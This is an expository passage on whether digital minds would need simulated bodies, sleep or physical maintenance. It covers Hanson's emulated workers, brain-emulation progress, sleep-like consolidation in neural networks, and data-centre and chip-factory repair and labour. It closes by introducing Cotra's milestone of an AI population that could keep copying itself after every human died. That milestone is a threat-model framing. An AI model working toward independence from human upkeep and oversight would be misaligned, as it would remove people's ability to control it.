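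Hanson told Gizmodo that most ems would do desk jobs such as engineering or finance in virtual offices, and that almost all of them would spend their free time in virtual reality too. Some would assemble or clean things, using robot bodies sized and shaped for the task. Fast ems would need small robots, because to a mind running at a thousand times human speed, lifting a full-sized arm in half a second would seem to take more than eight minutes. Hanson estimates that a body about a millimetre tall would feel natural to such an em, although gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger.

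Ems keep simulated bodies largely because nobody understands their brains well enough to redesign them. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy a brain without knowing how most of it works, so they can make a limited set of useful tweaks but can't reorganise it. The copy still needs sleep, and it still has regions that normally receive signals from eyes and fingers and others that send commands to muscles. The easiest way to get work out of it is to supply the signals it would normally get from a body.

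An em is also easier to immerse in a virtual world than a living person is. Someone in a headset can feel its weight and the real floor underfoot. A computer can feed signals directly into an em's emulated eyes, ears and skin, so there is no headset to notice.

Even an em on very low wages could live in a palace, because the computer needs to draw only the room the em is in, and a palace room costs about as much to simulate as a damp hut. But a servant who could hold an intelligent conversation might need about as much computing as another em, and Hanson expects such characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds.

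An em's virtual body also can't go everywhere, because its brain stays on its chips and signals take time to travel. Light takes 0.1 milliseconds to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson says two such ems could meet comfortably in virtual reality if they were at most about 15 kilometres apart.

Hanson thinks a virtual world that could pass an em's careful inspection might need many times as much computing as the em's brain. But people already work and play comfortably in video games that need far less computing than an emulated brain would, so he expects simple worlds to be good enough for the vast majority of what ems do. Engineers might reduce the computing further by skipping the early stages of vision. They could send lines and areas directly to the neurons that would have detected them, instead of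 sending every point of light to the emulated eye. This would be a mild version of the first stage of Moravec's streamlining.

The two forecasts differ partly because Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, so his ems compete mainly with other ems, who bear the same costs. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) objected that engineers usually build a new kind of machine long before they can copy a living one. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. This objection has held up well so far. Working with Claude, an AI built from scratch, Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier, while nobody has yet emulated even a mouse. If human emulations do arrive, they will probably have to compete with minds that never needed a body, as Moravec expected.

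### What a simulated body costs to run

Moravec counted storage, but a simulated body also needs constant computation. The two can differ greatly, because a mountain that nobody is looking at takes up memory but needs almost no computation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collects estimates of the computation needed, in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations a second), assuming that the mind runs at normal human speed.

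| What the computer simulates | Teraflops |
|---|---|
| A body with about 600 muscles | about 100 |
| Vision | 518 to 1,037 |
| Sound in a room 2 metres long, wide and high | up to 16 |
| Total | about 620 to 1,150 |

The body estimate is scaled up from a simulation of 30 muscles in the arm and shoulder, which took one processor 240 seconds per frame. The vision estimate is for images that could pass as real, updated 30 times a second.

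Both estimates could be too high. A simpler body with 200 rigid bones already ran on an ordinary workstation, and human eyes see sharply only near the centre of view, so the computer could show the rest in less detail. Sound takes more computing in larger rooms, so a concert hall would need shortcuts. Sandberg and Bostrom expected balance to need very little computing and smell to be fairly simple, but realistic touch may need updating a thousand times a second.

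Simulating a body and its surroundings takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. How large this is compared with the computation for the brain depends on how closely engineers have to copy the brain, which nobody knows.

| What the emulation represents | Operations a second for the brain | Extra cost of body and world |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | about 100% |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | about 0.1% |
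| Electrical activity in many parts of each neuron | 10²² | about 0.00001% |

More recent figures fall between the first two rows. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second. At that rate, a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating a body and world would add between 0.3% and 4%. Human neurons may take more computation to simulate than mouse neurons, which would make that percentage smaller. Running the mind faster wouldn't change the percentage, because the computer would have to speed up the body and world by the same factor.

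If the extra cost is 0.1%, about one in every thousand computers running ems is simulating their bodies and offices. An employer who removed the bodies would lose money if the ems became even 0.2% less productive as a result. But if a mind needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same computers could run twice as many copies of it without a body. In an economy where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, employers will soon replace a worker with a body if one without a body is equally good and costs half as much.

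A less realistic world would take less computing power to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a convincing simulation, which is hard or impossible to tell from reality, from an adequate one, which gives the mind enough of the right information to function. They thought the game software of 2008 could probably provide an adequate world. They expected an emulation to need a convincing one only for its long-term mental well-being, since a person might find an adequate world confining. But people are fairly easy to fool, accepting changes of 20% in the length of an object they aren't watching closely and 3% in one they are.

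Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of large brains more than processing speed does. This makes Moravec's choice to count storage more reasonable than it first appears, but it doesn't make his ratio correct. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of every neuron and its connections would need 8,000 terabytes, more than 50,000 times as much as the 150-gigabyte game.

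### The cost of a brain made for a body

An emulation with a simulated body, like Moravec's diver, also has to run the parts of the mind that interpret sensations. Estimates for simulating a body leave these out because they belong to the brain, but they may take much more computation than the body itself. A large part of the human cortex deals with vision. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, although most of them are tiny and have few connections. If an emulation gave up its body and could also stop running most of these parts of the brain, it might need tens of per cent less computation.

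To save that much, engineers would need to know what else those regions do. If the embodied cognition school described earlier is even partly right, people use their systems for seeing and gripping to think about abstract subjects. The few people born without a cerebellum can often walk and talk, but many have trouble with speech and learning as well as movement. So removing a part of the brain that seems to serve the body could also damage thought.

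This is Moravec and Hanson's main disagreement about the emulated mind itself. Moravec's streamlining requires engineers who can replace large parts of a mind and keep the rest working, while Hanson assumes they can make only small adjustments. Hanson's assumption seems more plausible for the first emulations, because copying a brain would take less understanding than redesigning one. For those emulations, simulating a body would take less work than removing the need for it.

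Emulated people might have less reason to keep simulated bodies as engineers learn more. Running an emulated person on less hardware would take much the same knowledge as removing their dependence on a body. The body would therefore take up a larger share of the computing at about the time it became possible to do without one. Some emulated people might still keep their bodies because they liked having them, if they could afford the hardware.

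An AI built from scratch has much less reason to keep a simulated body, because it has no brain regions that process signals from fingers. It may still use one for a particular job. In the November robot test, general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid in simulated rooms, and they could return to text and code afterward. Developers also train robot controllers in simulation, where a fall doesn't damage anything. A company might give its AI a face and a voice to make it easier to talk to, but the face would be more like the chess program's picture of a board, since the AI needn't feel anything through it.

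An AI that had learned everything through a simulated body would be an exception, though today's leading models were not made this way. If developers followed Dreyfus or Brooks and raised an AI from the start with limbs, needs and a risk of injury, its thinking might depend on these as much as a person's does.

### How close is brain emulation?

Brain emulations would have the best reason to keep a simulated body, but none exist yet. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation, which reproduces the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour, from simulation, which only has to produce similar behaviour. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

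To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and recordings of how its neurons behave. They have complete wiring maps only for small animals, and they haven't yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling each neuron apart.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | about half |
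| Zebrafish larva | whole brain imaged, but tracing and checking unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | whole adult brain | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | about a million, or 1% |
| Human | about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | small samples from patients |

The cost of mapping neurons has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original roundworm map cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish work costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion to map. The images would fill more than two zettabytes, over ten million times Moravec's estimate for the finished mind. Most of that data would record fine detail that a working emulation might not need, but researchers don't yet know which details they can discard.

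Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more optimistic, and predicts that the first human brain will probably run on a computer, connected to a virtual body, within the next few decades. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years, and that human checking alone would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. The essay describes how it could now be done in about five years for $100 million, using a gel that enlarges the tissue, coloured labels to tell neurons apart, and AI to trace them.

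A wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, or how hormones and other chemicals change the whole network's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues say most models still leave out the chemicals that adjust brain activity, and researchers don't yet routinely connect their models to simulated bodies.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that appeared to behave as an emulation should, walking toward food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and beginning to eat. The chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), its engineers combined an existing model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections with an existing simulated body that had 87 joints.

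The brain and body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. When the simulated fly touched sugar or collected dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons. The brain model calculated how the activity spread. The program then read a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and translated their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body then moved, which changed what the fly sensed next.

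Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the simulated body's controllers had already learned to walk and groom, so the brain model only had to choose between a few ready-made actions. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's model included none of them. Preserving Hope argues that a short script that made the fly groom when it was dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies argues that even random signals could produce movement that looks like fly behaviour when they pass through a body like this.

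Eon concedes much of the criticism in its account of the project. It calls the visual system's activity "decorative" because that activity had little effect on what the fly did, and it acknowledges that the engineers chose some links between brain and body by hand. The model also lacked most of what makes a fly behave differently from one hour to the next, including hunger, hormones and learning. The project was useful engineering, since somebody has to work out how to connect a brain model to a body, but the video is poor evidence that the model worked as a fly's brain does in life.

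A deliberately absurd experiment supports the same point. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate signals from the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and this training made up for the mismatched brain well enough that the fly walked very realistically.

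In similar demonstrations, which followed the release of a wiring map of the male fly's central nervous system, virtual flies played the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the available code and found that most of the demonstrations didn't connect sensation to movement in a complete loop. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of visual input.

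These experiments show that engineers emulating a human would have to know which signals a real body sends to the brain, and how the brain's commands become movements, for thousands of muscles and sensations at once. Estimates of computing power leave out this difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a new emulation might need time and effort to learn to use an unfamiliar body. If its simulated body corrected every mistake, observers might not notice that the brain was badly copied. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests that interfere with the brain as well as observe behaviour. If switching off a particular group of neurons makes a living fly turn in circles, switching off the same group in a faithful emulation should have the same effect.

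## Would an AI need sleep, rest or play?

A sleeping animal can't feed, mate or watch for predators, yet almost every animal sleeps. Sleep must provide a benefit that outweighs these disadvantages. An AI would need sleep only if its network needed the same benefit and couldn't get it while running.

### What sleep does for animals

Biologists have several explanations for sleep, and more than one may be right. One is that sleep clears the waste that working brain cells produce, including the protein fragments that build up in Alzheimer's disease. In 2013 Lulu Xie and colleagues reported that the spaces between brain cells in mice grew by about 60% during sleep and that waste drained faster. This explanation is now in dispute, because a 2024 study of mice at Imperial College London found slower clearance during sleep. Either way, an artificial network doesn't need sleep for this purpose. A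 chip's main waste is heat, which cooling equipment removes while the chip runs. Chips also wear out, but engineers replace them instead of letting them rest.

Sleep also helps to store memories. In the brain, the hippocampus records the day's events quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly and holds general knowledge. After a rat runs through a maze, hippocampal cells that fired in sequence along the route repeat that sequence while the rat sleeps. According to *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), this replay moves memories into the neocortex and extracts general patterns from them instead of copying them exactly. An AI that learned from its own experience would need to do something similar. But brains do some of this work while awake, since recalling a new memory during the day also makes it more stable.

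Sleep has a different function in Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. They argue that a day of learning strengthens more of the brain's connections than it weakens, and that sleep scales them all back. Without this, they say, the connections would use more and more energy and eventually have no room left to grow. The numbers in an artificial network can also grow during training, but a programmer can shrink them slightly as part of every update, which takes very little computing and doesn't interrupt training. For example, if each update multiplies every number by 0.9999, a number that training never reinforces will fall to about 37% of its original size after 10,000 updates.

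### The kitten and the robot cat

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that animals sleep and play because of limits that machines don't share. A kitten pounces clumsily on imaginary prey because it has to practise while it is young, since an adult cat that hunted so badly would starve. Each generation has to learn to hunt almost from scratch, because the genome can't hold everything an adult cat has learned and nobody can copy a trained adult's brain into a kitten.

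A company that makes robot cats can load the same trained network into every new body. The network still has to adjust to small differences between bodies, such as a stiff leg. Developers can prepare it by changing the simulated body slightly in every training session, so that it learns to adapt quickly to new variations, including the real body. Branwen expects a new robot cat to be competent within seconds or minutes, while a newborn kitten needs at least half a year.

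If this doesn't work well enough, the robot cats can pool their experience. Each one can send the company complete recordings of what it sensed and did, and the company can train a single network on all the recordings. By contrast, people can pass on only what they can say, write or demonstrate.

Branwen applies the same reasoning to curiosity. An animal that explores must live long enough to benefit from what it finds. Each robot in a fleet could instead act on one assigned theory of how the world works until it succeeded or was wrecked. The whole fleet would learn from the result, though no single robot would look curious.

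Branwen's argument is strong for skills that every copy needs. AlphaGo Zero's three days of games against itself were a kind of play, and every later copy could start with the skill gained from them. The argument is weaker for things that only one copy has reason to learn, such as where a family keeps its plates, and for things that a company can't share, such as a client's private affairs.

Branwen also points out that GPT-4 did very well without any built-in need for rest or play. But GPT-4's weights didn't change after release, so it never had to add new memories without damaging old ones.

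### Networks that overwrite what they know

A network that does keep learning runs into catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network's knowledge is spread across the same weights, so adjusting them for something new overwrites what they held before. If a developer trains a network to recognise the digits 0 and 1, and then trains it only on 2 and 3, it will learn the new digits but start calling every 0 and 1 a 2 or a 3. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

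Some remedies for forgetting reserve part of the network for each task and freeze it. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) describes others that mix stored or artificially generated examples of old tasks into the new training. This is much like the replay in sleeping brains, and several groups have tried to copy sleep more closely.

Watkins, Kim and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, to pick out features in images without labels (*Using Sinusoidally-Modulated Noise as a Surrogate for Slow-Wave Sleep*, 2020). According to Discover's *Why Artificial Brains Need Sleep*, the units began to fire continuously, whatever signals they received, if training went on long enough without a break. "Almost in desperation", the researchers fed the network noise that rose and fell like the slow brain waves of deep sleep. This weakened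 the overactive units until noise alone no longer set them off, and the network became stable again.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Artificial brains may need sleep too* suggested that androids would probably need sleep, if further work confirmed the finding. But Garrett Kenyon, who led the research, conceded in Scientific American's *Lack of Sleep Could Be a Problem for AIs* that most AI researchers never encounter this instability, because their networks use mathematical operations that living neurons can't perform. The experiment is better evidence about machines that closely imitate brains than about the AI systems now in use.

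Other experiments used sleep to recover lost skills. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes work by Maxim Bazhenov's group in which a network learns a new task and then goes offline. While offline, it receives only noise, and the connections change between units that fire together. This restores performance on old tasks that learning the new one had damaged.

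Behrouz and colleagues designed a sleep phase for language models. Their model has several layers of memory that change at different rates. Before the model overwrites a fast-changing memory, it stops taking in new information and adds a small block of weights to a slower-changing one. It trains only this block until it can clear the fast-changing memory and still do what it did before. It then "dreams", writing practice material about what it has recently read and learning which kinds of material improve its answers.

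In one test, models answered questions about a passage that they could no longer see. The original model got 31.9% right, and ordinary training on the passage raised this only to 33.4%. The full sleep process raised it to 48.9%, but only to 35.7% without the dreaming. An earlier method that also had the model write its own practice material scored 46.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from that practice. A company could run this training on a spare copy while the original went on answering users.

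### Does the network have to stop?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network can do without an offline phase. Their network learned handwritten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. It could store 1,000 old examples. The nightly version went through the current digits and then stopped to practise on stored ones. The continuous version practised on 16 stored images alongside every 16 new ones.

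The continuous version mainly changed the connections that the current images weren't using. It also kept units that had just fired inactive for the next round, which freed more connections for practice. This second rule produced most of the gain in accuracy.

| | Continuous practice | Nightly practice |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy on all ten digits | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on new images as they arrived | 97.7% | 87.6% |
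| Temporary drop on old digits after a new pair | 1.5 points | 38.4 points |
| Stored images practised | about 270,000 | about 120,000 |
| Practice updates | 16,885 | 480 |
| Training time | 8.8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

This was a small task, and on a second split of the data a wider network with a nightly offline phase came within 0.3 points of the continuous one. But a standard method that also mixed old examples into the stream reached 91.5% without an offline phase, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual design. The offline phase took less computation and less time, but the network did badly on old digits until the next night.

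Even brains may not need to shut down completely. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that patches of cortex briefly go silent in sleep-deprived animals while they are awake. In a 2026 experiment, Driessen and colleagues used light to switch cells on and off in one half of the cortex of awake mice, and that half lost some of its need for sleep. Doing the same to both halves in sleep-deprived mice rescued their ability to store memories. The whole brain may sleep at once for reasons that have little to do with learning, such as saving energy or keeping the animal still in the dark.

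Many recent systems that researchers describe as sleeping don't follow anything like a nightly schedule. Language models compare each new word with all the text in view, so the computing grows with the square of the text's length. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, built models that periodically pause, go over this text several times, then clear it and keep a compressed version in a set of fast-changing weights.

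In one experiment, a model could see only 2,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so it would sleep more than sixty times while reading a 100,000-word novel. On maths problems that took six steps, its accuracy was 41.9% with one pass over the text and 61.5% with four. On eight-step problems, it rose from 21% to 27.2%. The extra passes slow training roughly in proportion to their number.

Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, put an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 on a daily schedule for ten simulated days, each with about 130,000 tokens of conversation. Every night the agent rewrote a text memory, but its weights never changed. Zou limited the memory's size using data on how much people forget. At the end, the agent answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% when it kept only the most recent text that fitted.

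Zou mainly wanted to test the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory of dreams. Hoel suggests that a single day's experience is too limited and repetitive for the brain to learn from it exactly, and that dreams distort it so the brain learns more general lessons. Zou therefore corrupted up to 40% of the day's messages before the agent rewrote its memory. Inserting passages from *Moby-Dick* made no consistent difference, because the agent recognised them as out of place. Replacing details with plausible but false ones lowered recall to 60%. Neither kind of corruption helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks, though Zou notes that a learner with less prior knowledge might benefit.

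The agent clearly benefited from organising its notes, but it needed to discard so much only because Zou had given it a roughly human memory limit. Ten days of these conversations would fill only a few megabytes. Zou didn't test an agent that kept every conversation and searched for what it needed.

In other systems, "sleep" means work done while no user is waiting. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave models the background to a maths problem before the question, so that they could write down conclusions that might be useful. The models could then reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computing when answering. When ten questions shared one background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. The method helped most when the question was easy to predict. A model used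 this way rests less than an ordinary one, because it works when it would otherwise be idle.

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called "dreaming" for its Claude agents. A scheduled process reads the records of many agents' past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and useful methods, and rewrites the memory they share. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its own tests, but gives no details about them. The feature resembles the pooling Branwen described, since one process can learn from many agents and update all of them.

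An AI may therefore need an offline phase without needing a night's rest. Suppose each copy of a model needs an hour of consolidation after nine hours of work. A company with ten copies can stagger the pauses so that nine are always working. Users wouldn't notice the pauses, but the company would need about 11% more hardware than if the copies never paused. If the copies can share what they learn, one spare copy might do the consolidation for all of them. A robot on Mars with only one computer would have to stop or slow down for a while, though not necessarily at night.

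Some researchers hope to avoid consolidation altogether. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the optimists' view that a model could keep its first six months at work as text in its context window and never update its weights. At Zou's 130,000 tokens a day, six months would be about 24 million tokens. Comparing every token with every other would take about 33,000 times as much computing as for a single day, so this plan depends on finding ways to handle long texts with less computing. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, but in November Patel still considered the lack of one a serious weakness of current models.

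### Emulated workers

An em would inherit the brain's need for sleep. Engineers could leave out the waste chemicals, but they might not know how to replace the brain's own machinery for replaying memories and scaling back connections. Running the em a thousand times faster would get it through eight hours of sleep in 29 seconds, but this wouldn't save any money because the computer would still have to do eight hours' worth of calculation.

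Hanson's solution is to copy a rested worker. Slate Star Codex explains it with the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day. The employer lets the surgeon sleep for one night and saves a copy. The copy operates until it gets tired, and then the employer deletes it and starts a fresh copy of the rested surgeon. If a thousand copies each work for twelve hours, the employer gets 12,000 hours of work from eight hours of sleep.

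The same method works for holidays. One em can spend every day on holiday while a thousand new copies of it go to work each morning. Each copy remembers a life of leisure and is ready for a single hard day, after which the employer deletes it. Hanson expects many ems to see deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening, and employers would choose those ems to copy.

Ems would also tire during the day. Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1% for each minute of work and that rest restores about 1% a minute. For the two to balance,

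0.1 × minutes of work = 1 × minutes of rest

so every ten minutes of work require one minute of rest. An hour's work costs 6% of performance and takes six minutes to recover from. Breaks then take up one eleventh of the working day, or about 65 minutes in twelve hours.

Long stretches of work also lower average performance. If an em works for one hour between breaks, its performance falls from 100% to 94% and averages 97%. If it works for two hours, its performance falls to 88% and averages 94%. Hanson therefore expects employers to design many tasks to take about an hour and to give them to short-lived copies he calls "spurs". A spur starts rested and ends when the task does, so it never takes a break.

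This works only for jobs where nothing needs to carry over from one day to the next. A surgeon restored from the same saved copy every morning would never learn from the previous day's operations. Today's language models are similar in that they start each task with the same weights. An em working for months on a scientific problem would have to remember its earlier attempts, so it would still need to sleep.

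## What maintenance would AI still need, and who would do it?

Unlike a human mind, which is lost when the brain dies, a digital mind can outlast any machine it runs on, provided that the hardware lets someone copy its contents, as today's chips do. Suppose a company keeps a model's file in three data centres, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. The real risk is higher because a war could destroy all three together. But another copy costs very little, since a model made of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, fits on one two-terabyte drive.

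A backup preserves a mind only as it was at the time of the backup. This hardly matters for a present-day model, because if one copy is interrupted, another can start the answer again. But an em restored from last night's backup would remember nothing from today.

Copying a file also doesn't produce another chip to run it on. Each machine that breaks leaves one fewer for the minds that share them. If nobody repaired or replaced the machines, they would all eventually stop, and there would be nothing left to run the surviving backups.

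### How often do the machines fail?

The best public records of hardware failures come from companies that train large models. Training spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. A single faulty chip can stop all the others, so the companies count failures carefully.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. That is 7.76 a day. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have

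7.76 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 = 47 a day

or about one every half hour. The individual chips were fairly reliable, since there was only one interruption for every 5.8 years of work by a chip. *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar example for network links. Even if each link lasted five years on average, training on 100,000 chips would probably run into its first failure within half an hour.

More recent figures are somewhat higher:

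| Source of the data | Chips | What happened | Per day at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 16,384 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 47 |
| Lablup, late 2025 | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 |
| Meta, 2026 | about 100,000 | one failure every 18 minutes | 80 |

The second row comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a cluster study involving several Korean companies. It recorded only 17 failures, so chance alone could easily have moved its figure by a quarter in either direction. The third row comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The three counts use different definitions of failure, so they can't show that chips are getting less reliable. But by all three counts, a cluster of this size will have dozens of failures every day.

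### What software can fix

Most of these failures don't require hands-on repair. About 78% of the Llama 3 interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, but people had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days, and software handled the rest.

During training, the system regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint. When something fails, a monitoring program identifies the server responsible, and the system replaces it with a spare, loads the last checkpoint and resumes training. Salpekar and colleagues tested such a monitoring program by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

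At 100,000 chips, even this takes too long. Restarting the whole cluster took up to 10 minutes, and with a failure every 18 minutes, that left only 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for useful work. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips. Each group trains a complete copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the groups regularly combine what they have learned. If a chip fails, only its own group stops. When that group is ready to rejoin, it copies the current state of the model from the others. This cut the delay to about 3 minutes per failure and raised the share of useful time to 80%.

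Many faults also disappear after a restart. In Lablup's cluster, the standard response to some memory errors was to restart the program, and the response to errors in the links between chips was to reset the chip. If the system could no longer detect a chip, operators rebooted the machine that held it.

In silent data corruption, a damaged chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Backups are a weaker defence against these faults because the system may save the wrong numbers along with the right ones. In one case at Meta, 32 of a model's two trillion numbers jumped by more than ten million. Engineers traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. They also built a tool that runs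 identical training steps on different servers and looks for results that don't match. Finding these faults is difficult, but it isn't physical work, so a capable AI could probably take it over.

### Which repairs need hands

Software can route work around a broken machine but doesn't repair it. Lablup's cluster had 60 machines for training and three spares. If 2% of the training machines broke permanently each month, the spares would last about two and a half months.

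The rate of permanent failure is hard to find. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If half of them did and nobody made those repairs, the stock of working machines would shrink by 1–2.5% a month.

| Time without repairs | Still working at 1% a month | Still working at 2.5% a month |
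|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 74% |
| 5 years | 55% | 22% |
| 10 years | 30% | 5% |

The figure of one half is a guess, and real machines would fail faster as they aged. Still, the decline would be slow enough for an AI spread over many machines to keep working for years on less and less hardware.

Repairs inside a data centre are often simple for a person. A technician may need to swap a memory module, clean dust off the end of an optical fibre, or replace a transceiver, the plug-in part that turns electrical signals into light. Microsoft says that servicing a fault in the usual way requires many technicians and takes hours to days.

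Cables are especially hard for robots to handle. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes racks with less than a millimetre between cables, and reports that people still do much of the installing, routing and replacing. The robot also has to avoid disconnecting neighbouring cables, in a building that must not be down for more than about 53 minutes a year. In tests at Microsoft, one robot arm moved the cables aside while a second inserted a transceiver into the port. Meta has been trying out robots that plug in network cables and press power buttons, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. By one count, such routine tasks take up 80% of many technicians' days.

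Engineers could instead change the hardware to suit simpler robots. They would have to do this for a data centre in orbit, where no technician can visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes putting processors and storage in cartridges that a mechanism like a library's book-retrieval system can pull out and replace. Crawling robots would carry the parts, and larger arms or visiting spacecraft would deal with solar panels, radiators and broken robots. This is only a design, and it assumes somebody on Earth keeps sending up new cartridges and robots.

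AI would still need data centres where its hardware is repaired, and factories to supply the parts. The opposing picture of the future, which has no repair shops, is right about the individual mind, because a model can move to another machine instead of waiting for its own to be repaired.

### The people behind the chips

Data centres already employ few people for their size. According to an analysis cited in *Information Age*, an AI data centre usually employs between 15 and 300 people. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which will cost $50 billion, is expected to have 1,000 permanent jobs, after employing 7,500 people during construction. Machines are taking over some of the building work. eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* describes ten autonomous machines that drive nearly 1,000 steel beams a day into the ground at a solar farm that will help power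 Hyperion.

A system that rarely fails may still need a lot of maintenance. In the training run on about 32,000 chips that Salpekar and colleagues describe, cooling caused only 2 of 678 interruptions because people look after the pumps and chillers. If they stopped, that number would be much higher.

Chip factories, known as fabs, are among the most automated workplaces, but they need more staff than data centres. Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) describes an Arizona plant owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. About 700 sealed pods carry silicon wafers between machines on overhead tracks, but the site still has around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff.

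A labour dispute at Samsung gave a rough idea of what happens when many of these people are missing. On 23 April 2026, about 40,000 people attended a union rally in South Korea. 24 Канал's *Компанія Samsung втратила 58% виробництва чипів за один день* reports the union's estimates that output fell by 18.4% in the highly automated factories that make memory chips, and by 58.1% on the more labour-intensive lines that make chips for other companies. The union had an interest in reporting large losses, and other staff were still at work. The rally also lasted only a day, and a machine that needs attention once a month will usually get through a day without it. The union had threatened an 18-day strike from 21 May, which would have been more informative, but the two sides settled the day before, according to 권 (2026) in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*.

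Samsung, one of the largest chipmakers, wants to run its factories with fewer people. The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics to shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030* (2026) reports that the company plans to bring in humanoid robots in stages. In November, 이 (2026) reported in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* that its chip division had set up a robotics team to automate the tasks in its fabs that still need human hands.

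The fabs depend on a long chain of other industries. Chen (2026) reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that a strike by concrete lorry drivers disrupted the construction of chip factories in South Korea in June 2026. Two months earlier, a conflict in the Middle East had raised fears about supplies of helium and hydrogen, which chipmakers need. TSMC replied that it had enough in stock and several suppliers. The industry would also be slow to replace a lost factory. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production.

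### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone that covers this whole chain. An AI population is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots as well as the software.

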